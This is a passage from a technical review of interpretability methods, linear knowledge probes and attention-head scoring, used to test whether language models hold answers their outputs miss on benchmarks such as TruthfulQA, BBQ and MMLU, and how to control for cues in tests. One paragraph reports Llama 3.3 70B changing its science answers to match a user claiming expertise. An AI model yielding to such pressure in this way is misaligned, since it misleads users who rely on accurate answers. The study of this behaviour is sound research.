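On TruthfulQA, the probe's advantage shrinks as models grow, from 22.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 14.2 for Qwen3 14B and 9.6 for Qwen3 32B. From 4B to 32B, the model's accuracy rose by 23 points and the probe's by about 10, so much of the model's improvement seems to come from using information that a linear probe could already find in the smaller model. Park and colleagues speculate that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones acquire knowledge they can't use reliably. Such training can't be the only cause of the gap, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as not trained this way, had gaps of 28.8 and 19.6 points.

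Editing one layer with a factor of 80 raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 79.5% to 84.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. This closed about a fifth of the gap for the smaller model and nearly half for the larger one.

GSM8k shows the opposite trend. The probe was a few points more accurate than Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, as accurate as Qwen3 4B, and 7 points less accurate than Qwen3 14B (56.6% against 63.5%). Editing one layer of Qwen3 14B raised its agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered its accuracy to 53.0%. A linear probe at a single token can miss information that later layers still use, so its accuracy isn't an upper limit on the model's knowledge.

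### Probes on other datasets

A probe that picks up a general signal of correctness should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Park and colleagues tested this by taking both subspaces from one dataset and editing the model on another. Most transfers had little effect or reduced agreement. The exceptions involved similar skills. Subspaces from TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points, although one test used four numbered options and the other used three lettered ones. Subspaces from the BBH language tasks raised agreement on GSM8k by 4.8 points. Moving subspaces from GSM8k or the language tasks to the algorithmic puzzles produced small gains and larger losses.

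Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred more broadly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional stories, worked on the others, but they failed when the model had changed its answers to MMLU science questions to match a user who claimed expertise, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but training on one dataset didn't find it. Steering the model along the shared direction slightly reduced its confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

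An evaluator who wants a knowledge probe for a new benchmark will therefore probably need labelled items from that benchmark, though the number can be modest. In Park and colleagues' tests, the edited model still beat the unedited one when the edit used only a tenth of the training data.

### Models that reason before answering

Boppana and colleagues also used their prediction probes to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early, and checked the probes' answers against the answer key. On MMLU, stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. The early answers therefore didn't reveal knowledge that the full reply lacked. Getting the answer early often didn't require a probe, because cutting off the reasoning and asking for a letter also recovered the final choice early on MMLU.

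How much information about the answer a hidden state contains before the reasoning starts depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), linear probes predicted the answers that five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters later gave. AUC was at least 0.99 on questions about anachronisms and social situations, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. The knowledge probe may have done poorly on GSM8k for the same reason, since a model that needs several written steps to compute an answer can't have that answer in its hidden state before it takes them.

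After a model has written its reasoning, probes can often detect that the reasoning went wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing five attempts at the same problem showed that the probe responds to errors in the particular attempt as well as to the difficulty of the problem. The signal is "diagnostic, not causal", according to the paper's subtitle. Detecting an error is easier than finding the right answer, since a probe that reliably flags B as wrong doesn't show whether A, C or D is right.

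Choosing among candidate answers is closer to a multiple-choice test. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared ways of doing this on eight benchmarks. Picking the candidate to which the model gave the highest likelihood scored 55.1 on average, linear probes trained on other datasets scored 59.5, and a more elaborate method that tracks how the hidden states change scored 73.1. Linear probes may therefore miss much of the information about correctness in a reasoning model's states, although a more flexible method can also more easily learn patterns in the test instead of detecting information in those states.

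## Reading the answer from single attention heads

*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2024) scores the options using weights the model already has, whereas training a linear probe means fitting thousands of new weights to known correct answers. An attention head at the final token compares its query with the keys at earlier tokens, and the strength of the match can serve as a score for each option.

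### The query-key score

For a single head, the query-key score (QK-score) of option i is

S(i) = q_N · k_tᵢ

Here q_N is the head's query at the final token N, and k_tᵢ is its key at tᵢ, the line break after option i. The head's answer is the option with the highest score. By the line break, the model has processed the option's whole text. In Llama 2 7B, a period at the end of the option worked about as well, while averaging over all the option's tokens gave poor results.

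Llama and many other models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that grows with the token's place in the prompt, so the product a head uses depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on their content. The QK-score leaves out the rotation so that an option's distance from the final token doesn't affect its score.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the query is (2, 0) and the rotation is 2° per token. The rotation multiplies each score by the cosine of 80°, 60°, 40° or 20°.

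| Option | Key | Distance to final token | Score without rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 40 tokens | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| B | (1.5, 0) | 30 tokens | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 20 tokens | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| D | (1.2, 0) | 10 tokens | 2.4 | 2.26 |

The head scores B highest on content alone, but with the rotation it scores D highest because D is closest. Real heads have many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds, so the effect is less simple.

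Some positional information remains in the QK-score, because earlier layers have already used the rotation. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested the head's actual attention weights, which include the rotation. For Llama 2 7B without solved examples, the two scores were within two points of each other on three of four tests, and the QK-score was about six points better on the fourth. So removing the rotation usually matters less than the example suggests.

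A head that attends almost entirely to one line break copies mostly the information stored there to the final token. The researchers therefore call these heads select-and-copy heads.

### Three ways to pick a head

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and most of them play no part in choosing an option. In the main experiments, the researchers measured every head's accuracy on a labelled 5% of each test, about 500 questions, then measured the most accurate head on the rest.

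If all 1,024 heads guessed independently among four options, the best would get about 31% on 500 questions by luck. Such luck can lead an evaluator to pick a poor head, though it doesn't inflate the reported accuracy, which is measured on other questions. Choosing one head in 1,024 takes at most 10 bits of information from the answer key, so the method can fit a test's quirks far less than a trained probe can. It can still pick a head that works better on that test than on others. In *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues used heads of Llama 3.1 8B to choose among eight solutions the model had written to each problem. On one set of mathematics problems, a head picked using that set was right 53.8% of the time, while a head picked using a different exam was right 40.2% of the time.

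A synthetic task needs no labelled benchmark questions. It works like the word-fragment test for Chinchilla, but with whole words. It may favour heads that only match identical words. Two of the five best heads on this task in Llama 2 7B were not among the best on any real test. Two others, L14 H24 and L14 H20, did well on both kinds of test. On the synthetic task, they stayed accurate with up to 24 options, while the accuracy of the model's own output fell below chance.

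HeadScore, the third method, needs questions but no answer key:

HeadScore = (average total attention to the options' line breaks) × (share of questions on which the head's top option is not its most frequent choice)

HeadScore is close to zero for a head that ignores the options or always picks D, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over four options. A perfect head and a head that picks at random both choose something other than their most frequent option about 75% of the time, so they get about the same HeadScore if they attend equally to the line breaks. In Llama 2 7B, the four most consistently accurate heads ranked in the top 20 by HeadScore on real tests. The method is therefore good for shortlisting heads, but an evaluator still needs some labelled questions to choose among them.

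### Typical gains and the largest ones

The 2026 revision of the study covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the gain over the model's output reached 27.4 points on HellaSwag and 49.8 on HaluDialogue, which tests choosing a suitable reply in a conversation. Results for eleven Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters are more typical. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension.

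| Test | Median gain | Largest gain | Largest loss | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.7 | +7.6 | −5.2 | 5 of 11 |
| CosmosQA | +5.6 | +28.6 | −2.2 | 1 of 11 |
| HellaSwag | +8.7 | +27.4 | −0.5 | 2 of 11 |
| HaluDialogue | +7.9 | +23.5 | −4.3 | 1 of 11 |

On MMLU, the test that depends most on knowledge, reading the answer from a single head is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Park and colleagues' linear probes likewise added little on most knowledge tests. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that their method captures how an option relates to the question better than it captures general knowledge.

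Permutation accuracy, here the share of questions answered correctly both before and after one random shuffle, shows a similar split. It rose from 15.8% to 50.8% for Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag but fell from 48.5% to 39.2% for Llama 2 70B on MMLU, where plain accuracy fell by only three points. The procedure selected the best head again after the shuffle, so these figures don't strictly measure how consistent one fixed head is.

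Single heads can also be strongly biased toward particular options. On MMLU, L14 H24 in Llama 2 7B was right on 58.5% of the questions whose answer was B and 14.4% of those whose answer was D. The figures for L14 H20 were 9.0% and 60.2%. An evaluator who reads answers from a head should rotate the options, just as for letter answers.

### Solved examples do much of the same work

The next table compares Llama 2 7B's output with its best head, with no solved examples in the prompt and with five.

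| Test | Output, none | Head, none | Output, five | Head, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.7% | 33.6% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| CosmosQA | 31.1% | 41.4% | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| HellaSwag | 26.5% | 33.0% | 34.6% | 42.3% |
| HaluDialogue | 21.1% | 37.1% | 35.6% | 42.8% |

On MMLU, five solved examples raise the output's accuracy well above the head's accuracy without them, and the head's advantage disappears. On HaluDialogue, they cut the head's advantage from 16 points to about 7. On HellaSwag, they help both the head and the output, so the gap stays at about 7 points. An evaluator who has only the zero-shot output should try adding solved examples before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge.

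Cloze scoring is another alternative that takes little compute. In a comparison on four-option questions without solved examples, it scored higher than the head on all four tests, including 38% to 35% on MMLU and 52% to 38% on HellaSwag.

A fine-tuned model provides better evidence that a head can retain an answer the output loses. After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on HaluDialogue, its output was right 92.3% of the time and its best head 90.5%. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the output's accuracy to 47.4%, but the head was still right 85.8% of the time. The model still had most of the information it needed to choose correctly, so the drop in its output's accuracy is weak evidence about its ability to judge the replies.

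Obozov and colleagues found that when models had to answer MMLU-Pro questions immediately, answers read from a single attention head were much more accurate than the models' output. Qwen3-14B scored 15.4% by its output and 45.0% by a head. When it could reason first, it scored 44.0% by its output and 42.3% by a head. With reasoning, the output did at least slightly better than the head in five of the eight models tested. The main exception was a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which still scored 35.2% by its output and 49.7% by a head. For most of these models, the head's large advantage seems to arise because models trained to reason do poorly when they must give a letter immediately.

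### Is the comparison fair?

The prompts in Tulchinskii and colleagues' main experiments also list "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options E and F, which are never correct. The model's output and the head choose among the same six options, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the researchers select the head by how well it does on a labelled sample, so they are unlikely to select one that often picks E or F. This gives the head an advantage, because the model's output is not corrected for any tendency to pick those options.

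This could explain a good part of some gains. If a model picks E or F on 40% of the questions, making it guess among A to D instead would add 10 points without any extra knowledge. "I don't know" may also be an honest answer, though it is scored as an error.

PriDe, which estimates and removes letter preferences, isn't a good substitute for a corrected output here. It lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HaluDialogue from 21.1% to 3.0%, and the researchers found that it works poorly with the two extra options. PriDe did better without those options but was still less accurate than the head when the prompt had no solved examples, so the extra options can't explain all of the head's gain. A fairer baseline would restrict the output to A, B, C and D and use the same 500 labelled questions to fit a constant for each letter, much as Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold between "yes" and "no".

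Comparing answers question by question shows more clearly what the head adds. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only the head was right on 8.0% of MMLU questions, and only the output was right on 6.1%. If both were right on the easy questions and their answers to the hard ones were random and independent, they would still disagree often, but each would be right alone about equally often. The head's net advantage is 1.9 percentage points. It was right on 24% of the questions the output got wrong, about the rate expected from random choice among four options. On CosmosQA, it was right on 48% of the questions the output got wrong, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

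In the researchers' layer-by-layer analysis of the distilled model, up to 22 of the 28 heads in a late layer chose the right option when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, no more than about half of the heads in any late layer chose the same option. Many errors therefore look more like the heads failing to agree than like later layers overwriting a clear answer. These results complicate the researchers' first proposal, that middle layers often select the right option and later layers revise it.

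### Removing the heads

To test whether models need these heads, Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the ten best heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell to near chance on most tests and sometimes fell below chance. As a control for general damage, they also zeroed ten random heads from layers 12 to 20, where most of the best heads are.

The ablation is more informative for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, because its output scores 60.3% without solved examples. Llama 2 7B starts at 26.7%, close to chance, so the ablation can hardly lower its accuracy. The ablation is good evidence that the selected heads matter as a group. It doesn't show that the model follows the QK-score of any one of them, because setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head copies. Zero may also be far from the head's usual output, which could itself disrupt later layers.

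### Heads that read the line break and heads that read the letter

Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option, whereas select-and-copy heads attend to the line break after that option. Both findings can hold because a model can use different heads to choose an option and to output its letter. The select-and-copy heads in Llama could play the same role as the content gatherers that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, which feed the correct letter heads. The Llama heads are mostly in the middle layers, which fits this role, but the ablation doesn't show which later heads use their output.

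In Llama 2 7B, scores based on the label token were almost useless without solved examples. They improved with five examples, but the improvement appeared in different heads from those that read the line break. Rosenthal and colleagues found letter-reading heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ranking heads by how much more they attended to one letter than to the others. Four heads ranked in the top ten with every set of labels.

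A forum post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, reports both kinds of head in Llama 3 models. It also tests what the heads at the line breaks could be reading, by putting the options before the question in half of the prompts. In those prompts, the model had not yet processed the question when it reached each line break, so the vector there could not mark the option as correct. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still got 91.8% on ARC Easy with the options first, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the correct letter in both orders.

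The model must therefore be able to compare the options with the question after reading both. A head could do this by matching a query that contains information about the question with keys that summarise the options. The QK-score measures this kind of match. But the post examined only heads with large direct effects, and the same heads might also use a right-or-wrong mark when one is available. Wong and colleagues changed Llama 3.2 3B's answers by editing such marks when the question came first.

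A head that reads the line break can still depend on the option labels. The best heads in Llama 2 7B lost accuracy when the researchers replaced A to D with other symbols, while those in Llama 3 8B were more stable. An evaluator who changes the labels should recheck the chosen head on questions with known answers in the new format.

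## Checking whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the test

A knowledge probe can learn a test's quirks far more easily than a method that only picks one attention head. With four options and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 16,388 adjustable weights, and researchers fit all of them to the answer key. The probe may decode what the model has computed about the question, or it may learn that right answers on this test often begin with "No". Hidden states contain the wording of the options, so the probe can find this pattern even if the model never uses it as evidence that an option is correct.

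A probe could also do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could predict the first digit of a correct sum even when the model's own sum was wrong. The model may have contained the right sum, or the probes may have learned to add. Probes that add should succeed in any layer that contains the two numbers, but these succeeded only in deeper layers, which makes it less likely that they were adding but doesn't rule it out.

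Doubts about what probes show are older than the work on multiple-choice tests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists the main questions: how much a probe can learn on its own, what baseline to compare it with, and whether the model uses what the probe finds. No single control answers all three. For a synthesis, the paper cites a 2022 survey by Yonatan Belinkov.

### Random labels

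Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. High accuracy could mean that the vectors encode grammar or that the probe has memorised each word's usual tag. To measure memorisation, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these invented tags. They called this a control task and defined

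selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may come only from its greater capacity to memorize. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

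*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because the control task does not resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower with vectors from a random model than with vectors from a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so comparing selectivity between models can be misleading.

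For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can pick a random option as the "correct" one for each question and keep that choice however the options are ordered. A control probe trained on these labels should stay at chance if no question appears in both the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that on a synthetic task with a 50% baseline, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. If a control probe beats chance on the test questions, the test set has leaked into training.

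A probe that stays at chance on random labels may still rely on a cue in the wording when trained on the real ones, because random labels destroy the link between the cue and the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property in question. This is too strong a conclusion for benchmark answers, since a probe that detects an opening "No" will also have high selectivity.

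A stricter control shuffles the labels only among examples that share the suspected cue, so a probe can still learn the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions. Such a probe could do well by working out the position and predicting its usual success rate, so the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the controls by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On BBQ, the equivalent would be to shuffle the correct answers among questions in which "undetermined" has the same letter, so that the control probe could learn to favour "undetermined" but not when to choose it.

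### The same probe without the question

The most direct check for cues in the options is to remove the question from every prompt, collect new hidden states, and train and test the same kind of probe on those. The new probe's accuracy shows how well a probe can do from the options alone.

The choices-only control can be too strict. Balepur and colleagues found that models can sometimes infer the question from the options, so a choices-only probe may draw on real knowledge. The control can also be too lenient, because it misses cues that exist only in the full prompt, such as when correct options tend to repeat a word from the question.

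### Correcting the output instead

A probe has studied labelled examples from the test, and the model's output has not. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can fit a correction to the output with the same labelled questions. If z holds the logits of the answer letters, the corrected logits are

z′ = Az + c

where A is a small matrix and c a set of constants. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) fits a correction of this form by ordinary logistic regression. The effect can be large. In *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024), a linear correction raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy on seven text-classification tasks from 47.8% to 60.2% without solved examples in the prompt. A probe that beats an uncorrected output by 12 points may have found nothing that such a correction wouldn't also provide.

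Even with the same labels, the probe is much more flexible than the correction. For four letters, the probe has 16,388 adjustable numbers and the correction has 20. The evaluator can narrow this difference by compressing the hidden states to a few dimensions or by using a simpler classifier. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) averages the hidden states of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the most similar average, which makes it hard to attribute any gain to a sophisticated classifier.

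The correction also has to match the suspected bias. On BBQ, for example, the constant has to apply to the "undetermined" option, whichever letter that option has.

### Splits, transfer and edits

When each question appears in several option orders, all its versions belong in the same split. Wong and colleagues did this, and grouped the questions again when they tuned their probes. Park and colleagues don't state whether they did. Their TruthfulQA splits hold 5,520 prompts, but the benchmark has 817 questions, so each question appears nearly seven times on average. If they divided the prompts at random, with 40% for training, about 95% of the test prompts would share a question with the training set. GSM8k is less of a concern. Its 10,552 test prompts are exactly eight times the 1,319 questions in the official test set, so they probably kept that set separate.

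Testing the probe on another dataset rules out cues found only in the original, but success there is less convincing if both datasets share a cue. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. The probes did poorly on mathematics but worked on other knowledge datasets, which the researchers take as evidence of something deeper than one dataset's quirks.

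A probe's signal may also come from the question rather than the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's success on each question from its own hidden states and from those of other models. On the full test sets, the other models' states did about as well, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's success could stand in for the other's. On the questions where they differed, a model's own states did about 5% better in factual tests and no better in mathematics. These probes predict whether a model will answer correctly rather than which option is right, but a knowledge probe needs the same comparison. If a probe of a weaker model's states finds as many right answers, the original probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the stronger model has hidden knowledge.

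Editing the hidden states tests whether the probe's directions affect the output, but the edit can work through a cue in the test as easily as through knowledge. A useful control is to repeat the edit with the scores of a choices-only probe as the target. If accuracy rises by a similar amount, the original gain is not evidence of knowledge. Removing a direction may leave a copy of the information elsewhere. The remedy is to train a new probe after the removal, as the title of *Refit the Probe* suggests.

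### The preference for "undetermined" on BBQ

The probe's largest gain is 29 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ's age questions. About half of BBQ's right answers are "undetermined", and the probe picks that option far more often than Llama does. Park and colleagues give the rates only as ranges across the two BBQ sets, but the order of the figures suggests that on the age questions Llama picks it 13% of the time and the probe 51%.

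On that reading, at least 26 points of the probe's 29-point gain come from choosing "undetermined" where Llama gave a definite answer. Llama scores 59.9%, and at most 13 of those points can come from questions whose answer is "undetermined". At least 46.9 must come from questions with a definite answer, which are worth only 50 points in total, so the probe can add at most 3.1 points there. The religion figures, 27% and 38%, are too close together for such a bound.

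The probe distinguishes most of the questions that lack the necessary information from those that don't. It scores 89.1% while choosing "undetermined" in 51% of cases, which is possible only if it is right in at least 88% of those cases. A simple preference for that option can't explain the result, since always choosing it would score 50%.

This distinction may be easy to learn from the form of the prompt. BBQ's templates create the answerable version by adding the missing facts to the unanswerable one, so unanswerable prompts are usually shorter. A choices-only probe cannot reveal whether the original probe relies on length, because removing the context also removes the difference in length. Evaluators should instead keep all prompts from the same template in one split and check how well length predicts the answer.

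Qwen 2.5 7B got 89.7% of the age questions right when it wrote its own answers, compared with 83.2% when it answered by letter and 92.5% for its probe. Removing the list of options therefore closed most of the gap between the model and its probe, which is some evidence that the probe's score reflects real ability.

### Cues in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's developers wrote many of its reference answers as paraphrases of each other to help graders judge free-form replies. In a multiple-choice test, these paraphrases reveal correct answers. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

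The tree uses two rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another, because it cannot be the only right answer. For example, one question asks about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", and its options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Each implies the other, so the rule eliminates both. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. At least one of the rules worked on all but 37 of 256 questions. A working version, in which a language model decided how to apply the rules, scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Turner later warned that a labelling mistake may have made the 79.6% figure slightly too high.

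The probe for Qwen scored 80.1% on TruthfulQA, but its closeness to 79.6% is a coincidence. Park and colleagues cut longer questions to four options by sampling three of the wrong ones. If two of five wrong options are paraphrases, both remain in only three of the ten possible samples, which weakens the elimination rule.

TruthfulQA's developers replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that models were probably not exploiting the shortcuts much, because nearly all of them did better on a new version with only two options. This is weak evidence, since guessing is easier with two options. It also comes from prompted models, and a probe trained on the answer key is more likely to learn a shortcut.

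The two-option version has its own cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features of its form, such as its length and its number of negations and hedging words. A classifier using only these features told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the negation count. According to the study's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, because "no" is often the right response to a misconception.

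Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether linear classifiers on hidden states learn these cues. They trained the classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length. With hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 26.7% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 63.4% on pairs written without regard to the cues. Training on 476 pairs chosen to minimise the cues raised accuracy on the 131 pairs to 45.0%. The smaller training set does not explain this improvement, because training on 476 randomly selected pairs gave 24.2%.

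Cleaning the training set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. The classifier for Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 58.8% on the reversed pairs before the cleaning and 57.3% after it, so the problem does not arise with every model. Park and colleagues used larger models and four-option prompts, so the size of the effect in their probes is unknown. Free answers support the probe results less on TruthfulQA than on BBQ. On TruthfulQA, Qwen scored 41.7% when it wrote its own answers, 58.8% when it chose a letter and 80.1% through the probe. Some gap is expected because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but the free answers provide no independent evidence of the extra knowledge.

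A similar doubt affects the largest gain that Tulchinskii and colleagues report, 49.8 points on HaluDialogue. This test comes from the HaluEval benchmark, and Turner and Kurzeja could correctly classify 82.6% of HaluEval's dialogue replies as genuine or invented using only their length. It is unclear how much of that cue remains in the four-option version.

### Which controls the studies ran

None of the three studies that decode answers to lettered questions reports a random-label control or a choices-only probe in its main experiments. Wong and colleagues grouped their splits, transferred probes from ARC Easy to Colors and edited the hidden states, but they were trying to locate a computation and did not claim a gap between the model's knowledge and its output. Tulchinskii and colleagues fitted PriDe to the output on the same 5% of questions they used to pick a head. They also picked heads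 on a synthetic task, so the selection could not exploit a benchmark's cues, and tested heads by removing them.

Park and colleagues chose prompts that balanced the answer letters but did not fit a correction to the output. Their best evidence that the probe did not just learn the test comes from other experiments. The edit worked with only a tenth of the training data, which makes memorisation unlikely, but a probe also needs few examples to learn a simple cue.

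They also drew new wrong options for the test questions ten times, without changing the probes. On TruthfulQA, editing six layers raised Llama's average accuracy from 56.4% to 73.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky set of wrong options. But the right answers stayed the same and the new wrong options came from the same writers, so the probes could still be relying on a difference in style between right and wrong answers.

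The partial transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ is harder to explain by cues in the wording. But the reported result measures agreement with the probe, not accuracy. Both tests also reward caution, so a learned preference for cautious answers could transfer between them.

The edit's effect on free answers is the best evidence that the probe found more than cues in the options, because the prompt contained no options. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, a net gain of about 20 answers at most. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on BBQ's age questions and fell by 0.9 points on GSM8k. These results are evidence of some hidden knowledge, but far less than the probe's 21-point gain on the multiple-choice version would suggest.

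### What remains of a 21-point gain

Suppose a model scores 59% on a test, a knowledge probe 80%, a choices-only probe 72% and the model's recalibrated output 66%. The knowledge probe beats the model's original score by 21 points, the recalibrated output by 14 and the choices-only probe by 8. Subtracting the gains from both controls (7 points for recalibration and 13 for the choices-only probe) from the 21 leaves only 1 point, but this assumes that the two controls correct the model's answers to entirely different questions. Eight points is a sensible first estimate because the knowledge probe should have to beat the better of the two controls.

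The totals alone cannot settle the matter. Depending on how the right answers overlap, the questions that the probe gets right and both controls get wrong could make up anywhere from 0% to 28% of the test. The evaluator has to compare the answers question by question. For 100 questions, the result might be:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one control right | 70 | 12 |
| Neither control right | 10 | 8 |

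Ten questions are candidates for hidden knowledge. Guessing among four options would get 4.5 of the 18 questions in the bottom row right on average, and correcting for guessing leaves about 7. This estimate is too low if the choices-only probe's correct answers came from real knowledge, and too high if the knowledge probe used a cue that appears only in the full prompt.

Sampling error matters too. With 300 questions, and one probe right and the other wrong on 30% of them, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points. Asking each question in eight orders would produce 2,400 prompts, but it would reduce the error much less than asking 2,400 different questions would.

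## Deciding whether a decoded answer counts as capability

Suppose a knowledge probe passes every control, so the right answer is present in a model's hidden states on questions the model gets wrong. Someone estimating the model's capability still has to decide whether to give it credit for those answers. More controls can't settle this, because people who agree on every measurement may disagree about what a capability is.

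### The case for counting it

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does when it has to express that knowledge (performance). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction. Infants, for example, may drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments that didn't require motor control, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if they had expected them to fall.

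On this view, a model can give a wrong letter even though it has the right information, because something superficial keeps that information out of the answer. The best evidence is that small changes can correct the answers. By editing hidden states, Park and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA to 73.5%, close to its probe's 76.3%. Villuri and colleagues raised a model's accuracy at checking logical arguments from 50% to 81% by moving one threshold. Changing a single number can hardly have taught the model that skill. Counting such answers as capability also makes practical sense, because anyone who has a model's weights can make the same changes.

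The analogy with infants is limited because staring is the infants' own behavior, not the output of a classifier trained on their brain activity. Firestone's approach therefore supports testing a model in other formats before concluding that it lacks a capability, but it doesn't go as far as crediting the model with whatever a probe decodes. Changing the format can also strengthen the evidence that a capability is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language in case chimpanzees' vocal tracts were all that kept them from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying competence.

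### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured hidden knowledge on questions without options. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Given a set of candidate answers and a score for each,

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher)/(all correct–incorrect pairs)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

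The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidates were 1,000 sampled answers per question, plus the reference answer if the model had not produced it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B mostly answered BMW:

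| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

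A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. But as with lettered questions, it would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the external scores.

A probe can also get a perfect K when it gives every answer a low probability of being correct. In the Volvo example, even the top candidate gets less than 50%, so a 50% cutoff applied to each answer separately would reject all six. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, which may have helped the probe rank them above the others.

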